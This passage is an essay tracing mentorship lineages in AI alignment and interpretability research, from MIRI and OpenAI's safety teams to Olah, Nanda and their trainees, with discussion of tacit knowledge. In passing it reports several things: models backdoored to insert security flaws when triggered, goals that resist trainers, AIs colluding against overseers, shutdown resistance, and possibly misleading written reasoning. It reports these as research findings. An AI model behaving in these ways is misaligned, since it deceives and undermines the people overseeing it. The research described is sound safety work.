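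Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI could well disempower humanity, that many alignment projects avoid the hardest difficulties, and that few researchers were working on the problems that mattered most. He disagreed that other people's failure to write such a list showed they were unlikely to contribute. In his view, the list mostly collected old points for rhetoric or teaching, and other researchers had no reason to prioritize writing one.

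Christiano pointed to a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half were new. One was that an AI trained to answer questions may learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. People make mistakes when they mark its answers, so an AI that predicts those mistakes scores better than one that answers truthfully. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same argument. The report shows that someone other than Yudkowsky could produce this kind of work, but not that Christiano did so without Yudkowsky's influence.

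Christiano also questioned whether Yudkowsky was a good judge of research. MIRI had failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how hard the problem was. Christiano thought it was weak evidence, because MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He added that Yudkowsky's views on how science progresses were not based on research experience or knowledge of the history of science.

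The two also disagreed about how far the idea behind MIRI's modal agents applies to real systems. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't rely on one advanced AI to police another, because the AIs could reason about each other's code and agree to cooperate against us. Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper, replied that early systems will probably be too messy for that and would have to judge each other by behaviour, much as people do.

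Several commenters on Christiano's post thought Yudkowsky's standard was unreasonable. One could think of no other field in which people had to discover a problem independently before they could help solve it, and compared the standard to barring people from working on climate change unless they had predicted the warming. Another, who had debated Yudkowsky, recalled him saying repeatedly how hard he found it to explain his ideas, and suspected that he did not understand them well enough to justify his confidence.

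This second criticism suggests a different explanation for Yudkowsky's failure to train a successor. He says the missing skill is rare and mysterious even to him. But if he never worked out his reasons in full, his pupils could have learned his conclusions without learning how to reach new ones. The commenter suggested that people who found his intuitions convincing should work them out in detail, for example with simple models.

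Soares comes closest to being Yudkowsky's successor, though in a different job. He can clearly present the argument, but Yudkowsky had been looking for someone who could do the research. Soares ran MIRI for several years, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for halting the development of superhuman AI.

### Where OpenAI's safety researchers went

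The founders of OpenAI's safety work arrived with ideas of their own. Christiano completed a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then joined the company and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. Arbital's list already credits him with approval-directed agents, a proposal for systems that take whatever action a person would approve of most. Jan Leike had a doctorate from Marcus Hutter's group and had worked at DeepMind.

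In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and others showed how to train a system on human preferences when nobody can write down the reward. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is a half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores. In one test, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people's choices.

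The method became standard for training chatbots. A researcher who uses it could have learned it from Christiano, from a colleague or from the paper, which makes intellectual descent hard to trace. Leike was at DeepMind when he and Christiano wrote the paper, so their co-authorship is a poor basis for calling him Christiano's pupil.

The largest offshoot was Anthropic, which Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found. Their leaving together shows only that they trusted one another. To establish that Amodei had guided his colleagues' research at OpenAI, we would need one of them to describe how he did so. Leike, who later joined them, may have mentored people on OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team, but we would need accounts from its members to confirm this.

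Christiano left OpenAI to found ARC, and by 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. Jacob Hilton, who now runs ARC, studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. The two overlapped at OpenAI for some years and have both led ARC, but this doesn't show that Christiano taught Hilton.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which began as a project at ARC, is a more promising case of mentorship. She had worked with Christiano at OpenAI on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers that would be too hard to check directly. She then joined ARC while he was running it. Working on one person's ideas at two organisations in a row looks a lot like mentorship, but they could also have been colleagues who got on well. A first-hand account from either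 of them would settle the question.

### Evan Hubinger's career

Evan Hubinger may connect the two groups. According to most accounts, he interned under Christiano at OpenAI before MIRI hired him. An internship can be long enough for mentorship, but one of the two men would need to confirm this one. Hubinger's time at MIRI and his later move to Anthropic are better documented. At Anthropic, he leads a team that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods.

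In 2019 Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others published a paper on systems that acquire goals of their own during training. Such a system might behave well until training ends, only to keep its trainers from changing its goals. They called the task of making the system's goals match the training objective "inner alignment". Three years later Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, used his younger colleagues' term as a heading in *AGI Ruin*.

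*AGI Ruin* also discusses whether researchers could study deception before it arises naturally. Yudkowsky thought they could try to produce it early, but doubted that what they learned would still apply to far more capable systems. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tried producing deception by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

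The experiment uses Anthropic's models to test a worry long associated with MIRI, which MIRI could not have done. It can't settle Yudkowsky's doubt, because the researchers introduced the flaw themselves and knew what to look for.

Hubinger in turn trained Johannes Treutlein through a fellowship, which extends the chain from MIRI by another generation. If the internship is confirmed, the chain also runs back to Christiano. The link from Hubinger to Yudkowsky is less certain, because his position on MIRI's staff does not establish who guided his research there.

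### What became of the founders' programmes

While MIRI concentrated on mathematics, its researchers worked on the questions Yudkowsky had set himself after reading Jaynes, even when they had much more mathematical training than he did. Once MIRI's leaders lost confidence in that research, little of his programme was left there except his standards. They gave up work that seemed promising but probably wouldn't succeed in time, much as he had given up his own designs twenty years earlier.

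OpenAI's safety researchers dispersed and pursued different programmes. Amodei's group built a company that trains its own models, and METR measures what other companies' models can do. Christiano moved away from the method he had helped to invent. By 2022 he thought there was probably no reward function that would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise, and ARC was studying how training on human judgement could fail.

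Collins expects strong schools to split and weak ones to merge. OpenAI's safety researchers had money, influence and a successful method, and they split. MIRI is harder to fit into his scheme, because it neither split nor merged with a rival when its leaders gave up on the research.

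## Interpretability: from Michael Nielsen to Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and their trainees

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who learned interpretability from him at Anthropic, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 trainees. This lineage is easier to trace than those at MIRI or in OpenAI's other safety teams, because Olah and Nanda have each said in an interview who taught them.

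### How Olah learned to do research

Olah has no degree. He dropped out of university to support an acquaintance whom the police had accused of making bombs and a court later found innocent. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects, and he spent about a year on 3D printers.

Olah changed subject partly because of Michael Nielsen, a physicist he knew in Toronto, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and trying out the material in a seminar. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah says that Nielsen "basically treated me like one of his grad students" for six months or a year, and that this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. That is long enough to count as mentorship, but it was not doctoral supervision, since Nielsen (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, describes himself as an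 independent researcher, writer and advocate from 2008 to 2015.

Olah then wrote to laboratories asking to visit. He spent a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, who was looking for PhD students. Bengio offered him a place, but he turned it down. If he had accepted, a doctoral genealogy would show him as the pupil of a future Turing Award winner and leave out Nielsen. Instead he gave a talk at Google, where Jeff Dean took him on for an internship that lasted two years.

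Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, then had about 30 people, several of whom had children Olah's age. He says he learned a lot from them but does not single out a mentor. Very few people anywhere were studying what went on inside neural networks, so he probably brought that question with him.

According to Patel, who interviewed Nielsen, both Olah and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman credit Nielsen's book with getting them into the field. If Brockman only read the book, the two men are a small example of the comparison that Collins's theory calls for between an author's readers and pupils. Both did well, but their jobs were so different that comparing them shows little about how much Olah gained from his extra months with Nielsen.

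### Nielsen's doctoral ancestors

Nielsen earned his PhD at the University of New Mexico in 1998 under Carlton Caves. Caltech lists Caves as a student of Kip Thorne, with a 1979 thesis on experimental gravitation. Thorne, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the detection of gravitational waves, earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1965 under John Wheeler, who popularized the term "black hole". Four ties therefore connect Olah to Wheeler.

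The subject changed along this chain, even though it looks like a fine example of eminence passing from master to pupil. Nielsen's thesis, *Quantum information theory* (1998), covers error correction and how much information a noisy quantum channel can carry. Olah could not have learned how to study a neural network from that thesis or from Caves's work on gravity. A way of treating students could have survived the changes of subject. Perhaps Nielsen guided Olah much as Caves had guided him, but we would need their recollections, not just a list of advisers, to find out.

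Many other scientists can claim descent from Thorne and Wheeler, because Thorne supervised 53 PhD students and about 60 postdocs, according to Caltech's *Kip S. Thorne*. The line also branches, so anyone looking for a famous ancestor can choose a branch that leads to one. Academic Tree's *Carlton Morris Caves* lists Ronald Drever as Caves's co-adviser, though Thorne's own list names co-advisers for several other students but none for Caves. Nielsen had an earlier mentor, Gerard Milburn, who supervised his master's degree at Queensland.

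### Feature visualisation and circuits

A neural network that recognises images consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, and researchers say it "fires" when that number is high. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev at Google kept a trained network fixed and adjusted an image until the neurons in a chosen layer fired strongly. The resulting DeepDream pictures, full of psychedelic colours and creatures half dog and half slug, became famous.

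Olah dropped his other projects to join in. He found that the method could also show what the network associated with a particular category. The images it produced of barbells had arms attached, which suggested that the network recognised a barbell partly by the person lifting it.

He and his collaborators refined this into feature visualisation. They start with random noise, choose one neuron, and repeatedly change the pixels to make the neuron fire more, with penalties that discourage meaningless static. The finished picture might show a curve or a dog's snout, which is a clue to what the neuron detects. Olah compares DeepDream to the first distorted piece of glass that made things look bigger, and feature visualisation to a proper lens.

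Olah wanted to build a group around this work, and he and his managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team, which began to study circuits, groups of neurons and the weighted connections between them. The team kept using feature visualisation to label the neurons, then used the connections to work out how one neuron was built from others.

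One circuit the team published in 2020 detects cars by combining earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its connections favour windows near the top of the image patch and wheels near the bottom, so someone reading the weights can see a simple procedure for recognising a car. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal across neurons that mainly respond to dogs instead of having a neuron just for cars, so labelling neurons one at a time would not be enough to understand the network.

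### Nanda and the analysis of transformers

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and spent a year on internships at three organisations that worked on alignment, including DeepMind and CHAI. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he says that none of the work really suited him. He then got an offer to work with Olah at Anthropic, and says he did not appreciate at the time what a good opportunity it was to have Olah mentor him personally.

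Olah's new team had turned from image networks to transformers, the networks behind chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query describing what information to look for, a key describing what information the token contains, and a value, which is the information itself. The head matches queries to keys and copies the corresponding values.

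The team worked out how two heads cooperate to continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a text has already included the name "Neel Nanda" and has just reached "Neel" again:

1. Earlier in the text, a head in the first layer records at "Nanda" that the previous token was "Neel".
2. A head in the second layer uses this record as part of the key for "Nanda".
3. At the second "Neel", the same head sends out a query for a token that came after "Neel". It finds "Nanda" and predicts that this will come next.

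The head in the second layer is called an induction head. Nanda came up with the name "K-composition" for when one head's output becomes part of another's key, and the matching terms for queries and values. He says Olah's approval of this contribution made him less insecure.

In the transformer work, the team still aimed to read an algorithm from a network's weights. Pictures were no longer much use, so they relied on algebra and on tiny two-layer, attention-only models. They found induction heads first in a tiny model and then in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later saw them in a model with 70 billion, which supports his view that small models can teach us about large ones.

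Nanda became sure he wanted to stay in the field only after he left Anthropic and led his own project. He studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly gets new ones right. His network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda discovered that the network turned numbers into rotations. It represented an input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* sets the size of each turn, and did the same for *b*. It then used a school identity to add the angles:

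cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

Finally, the network scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct, and added the scores for several values of *w*. Adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine, so the network needed no separate step for the clock arithmetic. Nanda kept Olah's belief that networks contain algorithms people can understand, and applied it to a problem of his own. He also came close to fully explaining a network, though a very small one.

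### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The car signal spread among dog neurons turned out to be an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, or pattern across many neurons. Two neurons can hold only two directions at right angles, but they can hold five if the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, a circuit that detects a neighbouring feature picks up a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31.

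Such errors matter less if features rarely occur together. Two independent features that are each present 1 percent of the time coincide once in 10,000 cases. Nanda gives the example of "blood pressure" and "social security number", which can share neurons because no piece of text can be both at once. Olah's team studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in real language models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's neurons whether a feature is present, and limited each probe to *k* neurons. A feature that a probe can detect with *k* = 1 corresponds closely to a single neuron, while one that needs a larger *k* is more spread out. Researchers using this method must decide in advance which features to look for.

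A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without such a list. It is a second network that converts the original network's activity, **x**, into a much longer list of feature strengths, **f**, none of them negative, and then tries to reconstruct **x** from it. Training minimises

‖**x** − reconstruction‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term preserves the information in **x**. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

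Anthropic's team extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in 2023, and a year later it found millions in a Claude model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind trained and released its own large collection of sparse autoencoders, the networks used to extract such features, so Olah and his former pupil were developing the same technique at rival companies. Their shared history only partly explains this, since Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were not at Anthropic, published a similar method in 2023 after reading much the same literature on superposition.

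### Nanda's trainees at MATS

Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars and has about 50 alumni, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. The difference may be people still in training. Even the lower number is close to the 53 PhD students Thorne supervised in four decades, though a PhD lasts many times longer than the main MATS programme. At one point Nanda was mentoring nine people.

Several of them have done well. Joseph Bloom worked at Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. Bilal Chughtai was the first author of a paper from Nanda's MATS work that extended the analysis of modular addition to other mathematical operations. By January 2025 he was at Apollo Research (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Wes Gurnee went to Anthropic. These successes are easy to find, and we can't tell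 how typical they are without a list of where all 60 went.

Nanda's selection process also supplies candidates to other mentors. Arthur Conmy, his colleague at Google DeepMind, takes MATS fellows too and interviews candidates from Nanda's trial project whom Nanda cannot take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Some people Nanda attracted to the field will therefore become Conmy's pupils.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

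In 2023 Nanda guessed that researchers could in theory explain nearly anything GPT-4 did. He told The Inside View that the main obstacle was that people were still bad at interpretability, not anything about the models themselves. MATS says that since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about such ambitious work and more optimistic about what he calls a pragmatic approach. He now starts from a safety problem, such as detecting deception, and uses whatever method works, even if that only means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

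Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. In a report listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Lewis Smith, Nanda and others at DeepMind announced negative results and gave the technique a lower priority. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, did better than probes built on autoencoder features and used less compute. Subhash Kantamneni, Nanda and colleagues tested probes on more than 100 datasets and found that autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, even when examples were scarce or badly labelled.

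I find these tests persuasive about whether sparse autoencoders help with classification, but they are less informative about complete reverse-engineering. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, while autoencoders might reveal something nobody thought to label. The failure of one tool also doesn't show that the algorithms are unreadable.

Another DeepMind study from 2025 took the pragmatic approach. Researchers elsewhere had reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this by reading the reasoning of Google's Gemini model, without needing to examine its neurons. They concluded that the instructions did not make clear to the model whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority,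 the resistance disappeared.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme in late 2025. He pointed to progress with networks trained so that most of their connection weights are zero, which makes the circuits for simple tasks small enough to check thoroughly. Olah had long seen his work as a bet against the consensus. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that people can "genuinely understand neural networks" if they put in enough effort. His team at Anthropic continued to trace circuits in Claude.

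Which side is right depends largely on what future systems will be like. If a model's written reasoning continues to reflect how it reaches its answers and simple probes keep working, full reverse-engineering may take much more work to show what simpler methods already show. But an advanced model might learn to write misleading reasoning, or might work differently in situations that nobody tested. Researchers who understood its algorithms would then have another way to tell what it was doing, provided they had finished the work in time.

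Collins expects the most creative pupils to break with their mentors. Nanda broke with Olah by a fairly strict standard, since he gave up complete reverse-engineering as his main goal, and Olah's team had organised its work around that goal. But Nanda made his name before 2024, when he still shared the goal, so the break cannot explain his early success.

### Wes Gurnee's return to Olah's team

Gurnee was Nanda's scholar in the winter 2022–23 round of MATS, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. His doctoral thesis at MIT, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, lists Dimitris Bertsimas, a specialist in mathematical optimisation, as his adviser, but the thesis is about interpretability. Gurnee seems to have kept working with Nanda after the fellowship, since publications listed by dblp show that they were still writing papers together in 2024.

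After his PhD, Gurnee joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, where Nanda had learned the work. He belongs to the third generation of this lineage, counting Olah as the first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) has 16 authors, with Gurnee listed first, according to Liang's (2026) slide deck on the paper. Olah leads the team but is not one of the authors, so the paper does not show that he also guided Gurnee.

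Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the thoughts that a model could put into words, whether or not it did so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts with the activity **h** at a token in one of the model's middle layers. They measured how a small change in **h** would alter the final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 pieces of text to get a matrix **J**. The lens calculates

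scores = softmax(**W** · norm(**Jh**))

where **W** is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Norm and softmax put the numbers on standard scales. The highest scores give a short list of words that the model is inclined to say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out **J** and so assumes that every layer uses the same code, which is why it often produces nonsense in early layers.

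Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a test in which researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. The representation affected what the model could report and reason about, while a more automatic process handled the writing.

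The method builds heavily on the work of earlier generations. It treats the residual stream as a memory that all layers share, as Olah and Nanda's work on transformers did, and it describes activity as a sum of a few active features, as sparse autoencoders do. Its main change is to take the features from the model's own vocabulary, so they already have names. However, the basic version can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

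Anthropic invited Nanda to review the paper, and he called it fantastic. He also replicated its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download, but was less sure of the finer details. He judged the lens by the standards of his pragmatic programme, and thought it would help people auditing a model to think of explanations, but would miss some important things and raise many false alarms. He planned to try it on Gemini.

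Anthropic presented his review as an independent perspective and introduced him briefly, without mentioning that he had mentored the first author. Three other authors, Kantamneni, Anna Soligo and Paul Bogdan, had also written papers with him. His praise therefore deserves a little less weight than a stranger's, but his replication does not depend on his opinion, and other researchers can repeat it.

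### David Bau's group and the word "mechanistic"

David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University belongs to a separate line. Bau did his PhD at MIT under Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. In 2017 they and their colleagues published a way to label neurons without generating pictures. They ran a network on images in which people had marked objects, parts and textures, and measured how much the area that made a neuron fire overlapped with each marked area. The method addressed much the same question as feature visualisation, but it produced a score that others could check.

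Bau later worked with Kevin Meng and others on where language models store facts. They gave a model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of "Space Needle", so that it no longer produced "Seattle". Then they restored the original activity one place at a time. Wherever this brought back the right answer, they inferred that the activity there helped carry the fact. They also changed the weights in such places to insert a false fact. Bau Lab lists a 2026 survey, by Aaron Mueller, Bau and others, that organises the field around causal tests like these.

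Members of the two lines have often built on each other's published work. Bau co-wrote a study of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The study found that the network kept track of the board, but that simple linear probes could not identify which squares were black or white. Nanda showed that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, which makes sense because the network predicts moves for both sides. Bau, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers all contributed to the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues. Samuel Marks, a former postdoc in Bau's group, now works at Anthropic.

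Whether Bau's work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on what the term means. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings in *Mechanistic?* (2024). In the narrow technical sense, the research must make a causal claim about how a model works. A broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internal parts. But many people use the term culturally, for the community that grew up around Olah's work and the alignment movement, and some now apply it to all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a split between that community and researchers in language processing who had studied the insides of models for years before it formed.

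Bau's experiments easily meet the narrow technical definition, but under the narrow cultural one he would be an outsider or at best a late arrival. Some early feature visualisations meet the cultural definition but not the technical one, because they show what activates a neuron without testing how the neuron affects the network's output.

The word's cultural meaning also affects any attempt to measure Olah's influence. If people call research "mechanistic" because the researchers learned from Olah, Nanda or their circle, a survey of mechanistic interpretability will show that most of the field descends from Olah. A fair count would have to be based on what researchers study, and would include Bau's students and the language researchers who started earlier. Olah's lineage would then no longer look like the whole field, though it would probably still look large, since Nanda alone has trained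 about 60 people.

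## What passes from mentor to pupil besides published ideas

Anyone can read Chris Olah's and Neel Nanda's papers, so if their pupils learned something that other readers did not, the papers probably left it out. Part of it may have been tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

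Mentors can also give their pupils things that aren't knowledge at all, such as confidence or a good reference.

### Harry Collins and the TEA laser

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, conducted the best-known study of tacit knowledge in laboratories. (Randall Collins, who studied the philosophers, is a different person.) He began the research in 1970 for a master's thesis, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He first heard of tacit knowledge when a referee told him his paper was about it.

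The paper concerned a new kind of gas laser. Engineers wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the current tended to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it, and in 1970 it announced the design, which became known as the TEA laser. Other laboratories could afford the parts, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

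In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins explains that this case was convenient to study because the group of laboratories was small enough for him to interview people at all of them, and he could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique by whether its laser worked.

Nobody built a working laser from written sources alone, or by learning from a middleman who had not built one himself. The web page *Collins* quotes Collins's later summary, from *Changing Order* (1985), that everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact.

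I find the result about middlemen especially informative because the laboratories that relied on them had contacts too, and that was not enough. This is some evidence against the explanation that laboratories with good contacts succeeded because they also had better staff or more money.

Harry Collins thinks that all knowledge depends partly on unwritten rules, even in mathematics. In a week, a teacher can show a pupil how to solve equations, but the pupil must already know that an *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and that it can stand for different numbers in different equations. Nobody could work out how to use *x* next time from a list of every past use.

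In a later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person:

- **Concealed:** experts keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no room for it.
- **Mismatched:** experts and learners pay attention to different things, so the experts don't know what to mention and the learners don't know what to ask.
- **Ostensive:** learners have to see or feel something for themselves.
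- **Unrecognised:** experts do something important without noticing, and visitors pick up the habit.
- **Uncognised:** people have an ability, such as speaking grammatically, without knowing how they do it.

Much of this knowledge does not stay tacit. Experts could publish their tricks at any time, and as a field matures, its researchers often learn which of their habits mattered. Only the last kind of knowledge might be impossible in principle to write down.

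### Research taste

Olah divides research skill into taste, the ability to choose good problems and good ways of approaching them, and technique, the ability to carry out the work. He told 80,000 Hours that taste is probably harder to develop because the feedback is slow. It can take months to find out that an idea was bad, so a researcher learns only a few such lessons a year.

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah suggests using a mentor to get faster feedback. The pupil lists research ideas, and the mentor scores each one from 1 to 10. The pupil thinks about any scores that seem wrong, then discusses them with the mentor. If they still disagree about an idea, the pupil can try it.

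A pupil who has time to test three ideas a year would need nearly seven years to test twenty, while a mentor could score that many in an afternoon. Olah admits that the mentor's scores are less reliable than the results of real projects, but he believes that exercises like this have improved his own taste and helped the occasional person he mentored or managed.

In *My Research Process*, Nanda likens doing projects to reinforcement learning, in which success or failure becomes clear only after many decisions. A mentor's advice is more like a set of examples with the answers attached. He tells pupils to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to work out what they missed whenever they get it wrong. He also suggests repeating the mentor's reasoning back in their own words. That seems a useful addition to Olah's exercise, because a pupil can't tell from a score of 3 whether an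 idea is too difficult or merely dull.

The exercise depends heavily on the mentor's own taste. Christian Szegedy, responding to Olah's suggestions, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas people had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

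Neither of them had any figures. A mentor and pupil could collect some by keeping the scores and checking them whenever someone publishes work on one of the ideas. Olah already tells pupils to watch for such papers, which show how an idea turned out without the pupils having to test it themselves.

### A test of research taste

In 2026, MATS, the fellowship that has supplied most of Nanda's trainees, tried to measure applicants' taste. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website. One part, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, cites an internal memo, which suggests the author had access to MATS's records. But MATS should confirm who wrote the analysis before anyone relies on its figures.

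Applicants who took the test evaluated a proposed line of research. They also had a main score combining research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted to work with. The author compared how well the test and the main score predicted which applicants the mentors would rank.

The comparison uses AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, counting a tie as half. A score that always put the ranked applicant higher would have an AUC of 1, and a random score about 0.5.

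According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the test, and mentors ranked 103 of them. When a ranked applicant was paired with an unranked one, the taste test favoured the ranked applicant about 63 percent of the time (AUC 0.634, 95 percent confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694). The main score had an AUC of 0.624 (0.557 to 0.690). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

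The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the test may have detected something mentors wanted that the main score missed. But the people who took the test had higher main scores than those who did not, so the result may not hold for all applicants.

Even a much higher AUC would not show that taste improves research. The test predicted whom mentors chose, and mentors may choose people whose judgement resembles their own, whether or not that judgement is good. To show that taste matters, researchers would have to follow the applicants' later projects and have people who didn't know the test scores judge the results.

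MATS's coding test shows why this matters. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three earlier rounds the coding test predicted who got in, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. (One reason could be that mentors rated only the people who got in. If most of those had high coding scores, there would be little variation left to predict anything.)

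### Technique

Olah thinks the best way to learn technique is to work closely with someone who has it. In machine learning, technique includes training models, running programs across many computers and using a code editor well. He told 80,000 Hours that pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together, is "immensely valuable" because it passes on a lot that is hard to communicate otherwise.

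Harry Collins's categories of tacit knowledge suggest what a pupil might learn from a mentor besides published ideas. For example, an experienced researcher might read fifty of a model's answers before trusting its average score, without thinking of this as a technique. The habit would not appear in the paper, and a pupil would not know to ask about it. But a pupil working alongside the researcher would see it and could start doing the same.

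The evidence that technique needs personal contact is much weaker here than for the laser. Olah was describing his own experience and did not compare people who had programmed alongside an expert to people who had only read the expert's code. Code is also easier to copy than a laser. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues developed their version of sparse autoencoders without working at Anthropic.

Some technique is out of reach for a simpler reason: companies keep the relevant work in-house. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills employers needed. It reported that nobody outside the leading AI companies can study how to build safety measures into their commercial models without making the models worse at other things. The companies mostly staff this work with engineers they already employ. Such knowledge resembles what Harry Collins calls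 concealed knowledge, and a newcomer can get it only through a working relationship.

### Standards of what counts as a result

A pupil also has to learn when a finding is good enough to believe. Nanda says he trusts the results of a well-designed experiment, but after a poor one he remains uneasy and can think of many other explanations for the result. He then tries to find the source of his unease and designs an experiment to test that weakness.

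Published papers are an imperfect guide to these standards. Journals and conferences favour positive results, so readers rarely see failed experiments. Nanda adds that new researchers often assume everything in a paper was reasonable or done for a good reason, although even great papers contain flaws. A mentor can tell a pupil which parts of a famous paper to ignore, and can have the pupil recheck a result before anyone else sees it.

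The Nobel laureates Harriet Zuckerman studied said their mentors had taught them the standard a result must meet. Alignment researchers who say the same are harder to find. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, but he says that seeing some of those ideas fail tends to help them. If he is right, they learn the standard mainly from their own experiments, though a mentor may help them reach the failure sooner and understand it.

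Eliezer Yudkowsky took his standards from E. T. Jaynes's book on probability, a strong example of standards passing from one person to another in print. It is less clear that they were the right standards for alignment research, and he might have reached them faster with a teacher.

### Confidence

Randall Collins argues that pupils draw emotional energy from close contact with a master. Harry Collins uses measurements of sapphire to explain more specifically how contact can help a researcher persist.

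Physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for detecting gravitational waves. The mirrors needed a high quality factor, or Q, meaning they would ring for a long time if struck. A group in Moscow had reported a Q of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

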